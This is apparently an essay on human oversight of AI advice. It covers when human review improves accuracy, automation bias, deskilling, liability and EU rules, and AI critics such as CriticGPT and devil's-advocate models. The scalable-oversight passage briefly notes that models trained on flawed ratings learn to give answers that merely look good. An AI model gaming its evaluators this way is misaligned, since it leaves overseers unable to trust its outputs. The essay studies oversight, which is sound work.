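Some people conclude from results like this that it is sensible to defer to a system that is usually right, and that human checking can make its decisions worse. Others reply that accuracy is dangerous because it leads people to stop paying attention and lose their skill, so they miss the rare error, perhaps in the case where it matters most. The answer depends largely on how often the AI errs and how well people can spot its errors, including after years of mostly good advice.

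### When checking helps

Suppose a person reviews an AI's advice on 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong advice but also overrides 2% of the right advice. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong advice fixed | Right advice spoiled | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | +32 |
| 4% | 20 of 40 | 19 of 960 | +1 |
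| 1% | 5 of 10 | 20 of 990 | −15 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. A better AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix but about as many right answers to spoil. If a reviewer fixes a fraction *f* of the wrong advice and spoils a fraction *s* of the right advice, checking raises accuracy only when the share of advice that is wrong is above *s* / (*s* + *f*). Here that threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%.

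Real reviewers may end up wrong in far more than 2% of the cases an AI gets right. In the CORA experiment, physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). At these rates, checking would be more accurate than accepting every AI answer only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and it was wrong 12.5% of the time. This is a somewhat harsh test of checking, since the physicians had already committed to an answer. They might also have behaved differently with a worse AI.

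Checking also takes time. In the essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein warns about the danger of unchecked AI but grants that verifying an answer can easily take longer than producing it.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

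The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but when people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments in the review, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

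Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people gave too much weight to their own first answer, as they often do. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, so this would do little harm when that person's answer was usually better than the AI's, but a lot when it was usually worse.

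Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. Researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, which favours whichever was lucky, whereas an employer has to choose in advance. The pooled experiments also may not resemble real workplaces, and only three of them assigned people and the AI different parts of the work beforehand.

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but the pattern has not changed much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers on experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

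Only 171 of the 1,955 results measure the shortfall, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The experiments that did may be unusual. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and reach similar conclusions. However, explanations made no significant difference in the earlier review but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the later one. The later review also found better results where people and AI divided the work. These two findings from the later review are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

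This is good evidence that people often make decisions less accurate when they work with an AI that is better than they are. It does not support deferring to AI everywhere, because people who were better than the AI gained from having the final say. It also does not settle how to handle rare but serious errors, because an average across experiments gives little information about them.

### What the count leaves out

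The calculation above treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. Suppose instead that letting wrong advice through does ten times as much harm as spoiling right advice. With 1% of advice wrong, the reviewer then prevents 50 units of harm by fixing five errors and causes 20 by spoiling 20 right answers, so checking is clearly worthwhile. Checking does more good than harm when a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a spoiled answer. A missed cancer is probably more than four times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan.

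Checking the AI's advice can also be the wrong choice when some errors do more harm than others. If the AI flags a tumour and the doctor wrongly dismisses the flag, checking has led to the more harmful error, a missed cancer. So the same rule about checking shouldn't apply to every case, and in cancer screening a second look is most valuable when the AI has found nothing.

Errors also cluster in certain kinds of cases. Suppose the AI gives ten wrong answers in 1,000 cases, and eight of them fall among 100 unusual cases. Reviewing everything still leaves about 15 fewer right decisions overall. Reviewing only the unusual cases fixes four errors and spoils about two right answers, a small net gain. So even when an AI is accurate enough that reviewing every case does harm, reviewing some cases can help, provided that somebody can tell which ones. Routing by confidence, which leaves the AI to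 decide the cases where its confidence is high, is one attempt to identify them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of clustering in current language models. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 sets of four closely related ones, and put each question to 18 models several times. The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four questions correctly, four times each, in only 85.8% of the sets.

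Some of that drop is expected, because a model has 16 chances to fail in each set. But if errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 60% of the sets. The models passed many more than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

Learning from experience when to trust a model is hard. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a set of four questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right on every attempt, so a user who had tried those three would have had no warning about the fourth.

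Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions. People were not especially reliable either. In a human test of one question from each set, a single person got 90.8% right, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could answer. A person who checked everything might well therefore do more harm than good.

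People and models tended to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. People were most accurate on questions about pictures, where the models were least accurate, and about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. So a person could be good at checking a model's count of the mugs in a photograph but poor at checking its answer to a logic puzzle.

The last omission is that an accuracy figure describes only the cases on which it was measured. A system that is wrong 1% of the time in one hospital might be wrong 10% of the time in another with different scanners or patients. At the rates above, if the second hospital relied on the 1% figure and stopped checking, it would make 32 fewer right decisions in every 1,000. Similarly, the AI for sepsis treatment lost its advantage over doctors in some kinds of complicated cases.

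A hospital can notice this only if it keeps finding out the right answers independently of the AI. Experts could closely examine a random sample of cases, rather than every case, without seeing the AI's advice. The hospital could then use the results to decide when general checking is worthwhile.

### Whether accuracy makes people inattentive

So far the reviewer has caught half of the errors, however rare they were. Many researchers doubt this would last, because people have less reason to look for errors when they seldom find any.

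Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives the argument a simple mathematical form. A worker can either accept the AI's recommendation or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. The effort is a burden, so the worker makes it only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose the burden is a tenth of the value of a right decision, so that the worker checks only when the AI's chance of error is above 10%. If the chance is 11%, the worker checks and gets the case right. If it is 9%, the worker accepts the recommendation and is wrong 9% of the time, so the slightly better AI leads to worse decisions. As the AI approaches perfection, these errors nearly disappear, so combined accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

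The worker in this model behaves sensibly, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort. This becomes a problem if the worker has to do the checking but somebody else, such as a patient, is harmed by the error. The model also assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which overstates how reliable human checking is. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption for simplicity and argues that the tension would remain without it.

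To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications. They decided whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Each recruiter worked with no AI or with one of three AIs of different quality, and those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications, they judged 32 that counted. The accuracy and time figures for the three AI groups are estimates, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

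| AI assistance | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20 |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The best-known result is that recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with the worse one. They made the right decision one percentage point less often, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflects how confident the recruiters were, the gap is more pronounced but only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

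The evidence on time is stronger, though it does not quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer. This suggests more strongly that people look harder when they expect mistakes than that good advice makes them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The AI was right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time, so the firm would have done better without the recruiters. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with different words as well as different percentages (the firm was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other), so it is unclear what the recruiters reacted to.

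The results from the group with the perfect AI support Collins's reading. These recruiters were told that the AI's recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15% of cases and were wrong each time. More experienced recruiters overrode it more often, although their independence seems to have helped with the worse AI.

Inattention would also have to do a lot of harm to cancel out a large improvement in the AI. In the calculation above, the reviewer raises accuracy from the AI's 90% to 93.2%. If a better AI led the reviewer to stop checking altogether, decisions would improve only if the new AI was more than 93.2% accurate. A 99% accurate AI with no checking lets through 10 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 68 for the 90% accurate AI with an alert reviewer. Using the better AI unchecked is worse only if its 10 errors do far more harm on average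 than the 68, which is possible when errors cluster in the hardest cases.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a tool such as a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps control of the problem.

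In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

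People clearly accepted wrong answers that many of them could have caught, but deferring to the chatbot was not obviously a bad policy. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with access to it got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it. If they had behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, access would have helped more. It would have reduced their accuracy only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. They also had little reason to expect that somebody had rigged the chatbot. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be optimal when the system is better than the person.

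The increase in confidence is harder to defend. Someone who defers because the AI is probably right should be about as confident as the AI's record justifies, and these participants had no feedback on that record. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the AI gave them more wrong answers, so they apparently did not notice the errors.

A later experiment with 450 people shows that some of this overreliance came from lack of effort. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.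 Most jobs don't offer either so quickly. For example, a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) acknowledges that such experiments are generally hard to interpret, because following AI advice is usually rational and a drop in independent judgment may just be an efficient division of labour. Its experiment therefore made most of the available advice wrong, so that relying on it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This works only if participants could tell how bad the advice was. If they expected a normal chatbot, delegating may have been a reasonable mistake.

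### Loss of skill

Even when deferring is the best choice in each case, it may leave people less able to cope when the advice stops. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, an AI told players the best move at some critical moments. In others it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

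Players who were shown the best move played better at that moment, but on the following moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who received only an alert improved less at the critical moment, but they also played better afterwards. An alert gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players gained less from it. Both kinds of help were better overall than none.

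The researchers think that being told which move to play reduced players' effort and interrupted their thinking. Chess may exaggerate the problem, because a strong move can lead to a position that the player did not plan and does not understand. When a radiologist accepts advice on one patient's scan, it does not change the next patient's scan. Chess is more like a long course of treatment, where a doctor who follows a recommendation has to deal with its consequences later. The experiment covers changes within a game, not the gradual loss of skill over months or years.

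The best-known evidence on gradual loss of skill comes from an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Shaw and Nave cite as an example of deskilling. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI, a fall of about a fifth.

An observational study cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. A before-and-after comparison also has no group of doctors who never used AI. If the fall reflects lost skill, it matters when the AI is unavailable and when a doctor has to catch what the AI misses. For a clinic that always has the AI running, the number of growths doctors find with its help matters more.

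As reviewers lose skill, their checking becomes less useful and deferring to the AI becomes more sensible. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, and a reviewer who once fixed half of the wrong advice now fixes only a fifth. Checking then adds a net 2 right decisions per 1,000 cases instead of 32. Each step toward deferring may be reasonable but could still leave nobody able to notice when the AI gets worse. Regular practice without the AI might prevent this, though some decisions made during practice would be less accurate.

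Few trials could detect any of these changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They define two effects that trials should measure:

- The *habituation effect* compares people who have had the AI all along with people who are using it for the first time. Both groups have the AI when the comparison is made.
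- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Neither group has the AI at that point.

To measure both, they propose giving some people the AI from the start, never giving it to others, and introducing or withdrawing it at staggered times for the rest. A trial that randomly switches the AI on and off from case to case can mislead, because someone's unaided decisions may already reflect habits the AI has changed. Many existing trials work this way, so the shortage of evidence for gradual inattention or deskilling is not strong evidence against either.

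### Liability and the duty to oversee

Doctors also have to think about what happens to them if they are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors considered two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

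Some of this is fair, since ignoring a correct warning is worse than missing something that nobody noticed. But jurors see only the cases that ended badly. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a hundred false flags gets no credit in court, and one who orders a scan because of a false flag is much less likely to face a lawsuit. The radiologist is therefore safest accepting the AI's flags, even doubtful ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that this will lead to unnecessary scans.

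Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, so giving jurors this information seems to help radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, though radiologists may not have the time. The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who follow wrong advice, but not those who override right advice, would give doctors even more reason to defer.

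By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and can disregard or override the output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which might have helped Angela Lipps.

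The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors. Article 14 also mentions overreliance but not the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, and it does not require evidence that human oversight makes decisions more accurate. A hospital could therefore comply with it using reviewers who overrule correct advice more often than they fix wrong advice.

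## The case for AI critics that point out errors

A reviewer who rejects correct advice and accepts wrong advice needs a way to tell them apart. Supporters of AI critics think a second AI can provide a way by pointing to specific errors in the advising AI's answer. The reviewer then has to judge one claim instead of the whole answer. The claim might be that a cited court case does not exist, or that the patient is allergic to the recommended drug.

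The idea of using AI critics comes mainly from research on training AI. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters miss errors, the models learn to give answers that merely look good. Researchers call the problem of getting reliable human judgments about work that people find hard to evaluate *scalable oversight*. A rater who approves a faulty program makes much the same mistake as a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, so a remedy for one might help the other. One important difference is that a developer can collect several ratings of an answer and tolerate some bad ones, while a patient usually gets one decision.

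### Why finding fault might be easier

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) set out the argument in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and tested it at OpenAI. It starts from the observation that checking work is often easier than doing it. One of their test tasks was to put a list of words into alphabetical order. Checking a long sorted list takes less effort than sorting it. If a critic points to two neighbouring words in the wrong order, a person can confirm the error in a few seconds without having to search for it.

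Saunders and colleagues support this with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. For some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one could take very long. Similarly, a person who rates answers without help can only judge answers that are easy to check. A critic can find flaws for the person, who then only has to recognise whether a criticism is valid. This lets the person judge harder answers, by treating an answer as good if nobody can produce a valid criticism of it.

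The analogy assumes that the critic finds a flaw whenever there is one and that the person never accepts an invalid criticism, but neither is always true in practice. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but a critic that reports no errors is reassuring only if it usually finds them.

The argument also works better for some questions than others. A doctor can look up whether a dose is too high for a patient with a certain level of kidney function, but the criticism that a patient is unlikely to benefit from surgery may be as hard to judge as the original recommendation. Saunders and colleagues give the example of judging a plan to solve climate change, which may raise difficult economic questions that may in turn require predictions about the climate.

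Critics should also improve as AI models do, because developers can build them from the same kinds of models as the advising AI. People's unaided ability to find errors does not improve in this way. If the flaws in AI advice keep getting subtler, people reviewing it unaided will catch a shrinking share of them, while critics might keep up.

### Why some people want critics to be narrow

Saunders and colleagues credit several proposals from 2018 with the idea of using AI to help human evaluators. One was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers. The closest to a narrow critic is *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that year. In one of their examples, a person judges a fantasy novel written by an AI. Other AIs help by checking the spelling and grammar, summarising the plot and describing how the characters develop, which are all easier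 than writing a novel. The spelling checker is a narrow critic, and the plot summariser is a narrow interpreter. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues more generally for building advanced AI as a collection of services with limited tasks instead of as one general agent.

A narrow critic is easier to test than a broad one. A developer can give a citation checker a thousand citations, half of them invented, and count its mistakes. A similar test isn't possible for a critic that looks for anything wrong with a legal brief, because nobody has a complete list of what can be wrong with one.

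A narrow critic also has less opportunity to persuade people of something false. If it can only report "found" or "not found", it cannot write an eloquent argument against a correct brief. If its developers train it differently from the advising AI, it may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

A critic that checks for only one kind of error will miss others. A citation checker, for example, will catch an invented case in a legal brief but not a real case that the brief misdescribes. Several narrow critics together could catch more, but only the kinds of error that somebody thought of in advance.

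The best-known critics are specialised only in their task. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and OpenAI's later code critic started from the same base model as the ChatGPT it checked. Their results are evidence about critics in general, but they don't show whether a separately trained critic would do better.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a longer text. In one example, the summary places a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critic objected that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, since the story is about Minecraft. A reader can confirm this from the line that gives the king's full name.

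The texts in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others as well as they could. For the rest, people deliberately included a flaw that would be hard to spot and recorded what it was. Reviewers then listed as many flaws as they could find. Half of them worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight criticisms from the AI critic, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

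| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: reviewer found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries: reviewer found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

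The first row is the best evidence, because the researchers knew the flaw was there. The critic raised reviewers' chance of finding it by two-thirds without making them much slower. Its criticisms were clearly less helpful on average than the ones people wrote, so a critic can help its users without being better than they are. They can ignore its bad suggestions, though doing so takes some time.

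With the critic's help, reviewers made more criticisms, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. This matters less when an editor is improving a summary and can discard a few bad suggestions than when a doctor might drop a correct diagnosis because of one invalid criticism.

The results for model-written summaries are harder to interpret. Reviewers with the critic gave lower ratings, but nobody knew the right rating. The reviewers may have noticed real flaws, or the criticisms may have led them to give too much weight to trivial ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criticisms were nitpicks, and that a misleading criticism of a good summary can look just like a good criticism of a bad one. The task was also fairly easy, taking a person about ten minutes at most, and the reviewers came from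 the same group of contractors whose criticisms had trained the critic.

The experiments gave some support to the hope that critics improve with the models they check. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were also better at criticising their own work, and this improvement outweighed the added difficulty. Saunders and colleagues found similar but less consistent patterns on simpler tasks such as addition and sorting, and they see no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental.

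"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" also found that a model could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without being able to name the flaw. The gap between detecting flaws and naming them did not shrink as the models got larger. If the gap persists, a critic may detect errors that it cannot explain to the person deciding, and a narrower tool that only flags recommendations for another look might make better use of what the model can detect.

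### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code, where errors are easier to define. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and a program written to answer it, then quotes parts of the program and comments on what is wrong with them. The training had five steps.

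1. **Inserting bugs.** A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, edited it to add a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also tried the bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts.
2. **Ranking critiques.** The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from AI models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or included a nitpick, and then ranked them overall.
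3. **Training a reward model.** The researchers trained another model to predict these rankings, so that it could score new critiques without a person.
4. **Optimising the critic.** Using reinforcement learning, they adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. **Searching for a good critique.** When somebody used the critic, it generated many versions of its critique and picked one.

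The inserted bugs gave the contractors something specific to look for. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary program was better, but they agreed much more when they knew of a particular bug that a critique should mention. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

The search in the last step controls how many problems the critic reports. It makes the model start each comment by quoting a passage of the program. It then generates four ways to continue, keeps the best two and repeats this over four rounds, producing 28 candidate critiques. From these it chooses the one with the highest *r* + *λn*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a number the user of the method sets. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false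 alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for the people who use the critiques.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this is insecure because a file in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_private`, would also pass the check. Most programmers could overlook this while reading the code, but anyone can confirm it once they see the comment.

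The rest of the critique was less good. CriticGPT also correctly warned that an attacker could use a symbolic link, a shortcut in one folder that leads to a file in another, but its suggested replacement, which compares whole folder names, fixes only the naming problem. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated the severity of these other issues. So a programmer who read the critique would have learned about a real vulnerability, but would still have had to work out which comments mattered and how to fix the code.

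### What CriticGPT achieved

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tests. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not always know the relevant software libraries. The contractors were ordinary reviewers rather than the best available, and standard ChatGPT also beat them when asked to criticise the code.

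Training a critic for its particular job still helped. By a rough extrapolation, a version of ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as a CriticGPT without the search step. But that version of CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so its specialisation was a disadvantage when the test changed.

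In a fairer test, using bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written them. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone 60% of the time. Going by these preferences, adding a person did not improve CriticGPT's critiques.

Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did invent fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some but less often added their own, which fits both results. They helped filter out false alarms but left most of the searching to CriticGPT, and they often missed bugs that it missed.

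The most quoted result comes mainly from answers on subjects other than code. OpenAI researchers ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other reviewers rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

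The two figures don't cleanly compare reviewing with and without a critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and these were presumably worse than average. So part of the difference comes from which answers were re-examined, and part from the critiques themselves. Choosing cases for a second look could be valuable by itself in a hospital or a court. But reviewers found no serious problem in 76% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, and nobody knows how many of the answers they downgraded were really wrong.

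These results all concern finding problems, but McAleese and colleagues also tested whether a critic helps people choose the right answer. They gave contractors pairs of programs for difficult programming competition problems, in which one program passed all the tests and the other did not. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each program did not make them significantly more accurate.

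The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had generated many programs for each problem to find a correct one, which also produced convincing wrong ones, but they generated only one critique per program. The critic was an early version without the search step. A modern critic might do much better, since today's models are far stronger than those of 2024. Still, this was the paper's only direct test of whether people reach the right decision, and the large gains in finding bugs did not carry over to it.

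### Tests on people's decisions

To learn whether a critic reduces overreliance, researchers have to show people an AI's recommendation, add an objection, and see what they decide. One such experiment used a second opinion as the objection, another used a second model's explanation, and a third used a language model playing devil's advocate.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's recommendation on the screen. Some participants also saw a second opinion, attributed to either another person or another AI. When the second opinion was always visible, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether they thought the opinion came from a person or an AI.

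The researchers traced the problem to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. In another experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, these people may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure. If the result holds, it suggests that a critic should give its opinion selectively, or only when asked.

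A second opinion without reasons is only a weak version of a critic. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested second opinions that came with reasons, in the form of highlighted words. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with predictions from an AI that was wrong on eight of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and the words that supported it. Others also learned that a second model disagreed and saw the words that supported its view. This second group followed wrong predictions significantly less often, without a significant drop in accuracy.

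Accuracy did not rise significantly either. On a yes-or-no question, a person who stops following a wrong prediction gets the right answer, so accuracy would have risen if that had been the only change. Either people also rejected more right predictions, or the groups of about 45 were too small to show the gain. The researchers picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the second model's objection was wrong on 12 of the 20. In ordinary use, the models disagreed on about 10% of reviews, and the second model would have had nothing to object to on the rest.

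A further group saw the words for and against the prediction according to a single model, without a second model's objection. They followed wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw the objection. The effect therefore does not seem to come merely from having more to read, and it may matter that a separate system disagrees.

### The devil's advocate

The most direct test of a language model as a critic used groups, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The same researchers had earlier found that groups rely on wrong AI advice more than individuals do. A traditional remedy for groups that agree too easily is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view. People often do this half-heartedly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying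 the others, whereas a language model has no standing in the group to lose.

The researchers put 350 people into 120 groups, most with three members, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone first made their own prediction and then saw an AI's. The group discussed the case in a chat, each member gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the group's decision. In some groups, a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 joined the chat. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the view most members held at first. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout.

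In the interactive version that opposed the AI, the model checked each message to see first whether the person was analysing the case and then whether they were siding with the AI. If both were true, it challenged their reasoning in a sentence or two. Otherwise it did not reply.

Groups with this version made more accurate decisions than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 on a standardised scale, or roughly seven percentage points at most, and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The other three versions did not significantly improve accuracy. With four versions compared to the same control group, one result this close to the threshold could easily be luck.

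The experiment also does not show that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance, since none of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The version that only posted criticisms of the AI at the start may have made groups follow right recommendations slightly more often, although this too could be chance. Perhaps the criticisms led people to examine the case more carefully and sometimes conclude that the AI was right. Groups with the interactive version that opposed the AI did write considerably more in their discussions.

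The advising AI was unusually inaccurate. The researchers deliberately trained it on unrepresentative data, and it was right on average in only about 56% of the cases in the experiment. The critic always objected, so it was right almost as often as it was wrong. If the advising AI were right 90% of the time, nine in ten of the critic's objections would be false alarms.

Groups using the version that worked best rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did, and they rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. Some participants complained that this devil's advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had. If people judge a critic by how successful it makes them feel, they may switch off one that helps them.

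Other designs use the devil's advocate to protect people who disagree. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not test, a system that lets a junior member of a group send an objection privately. A language model then rephrases the objection and presents it as its own. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studies whether people in groups with unequal power feel safe, express their opinions and are satisfied when a devil's advocate takes part. These are reasonable goals for a hospital team where a nurse disagrees with a senior doctor and an AI, but they do not measure whether the team makes better decisions.

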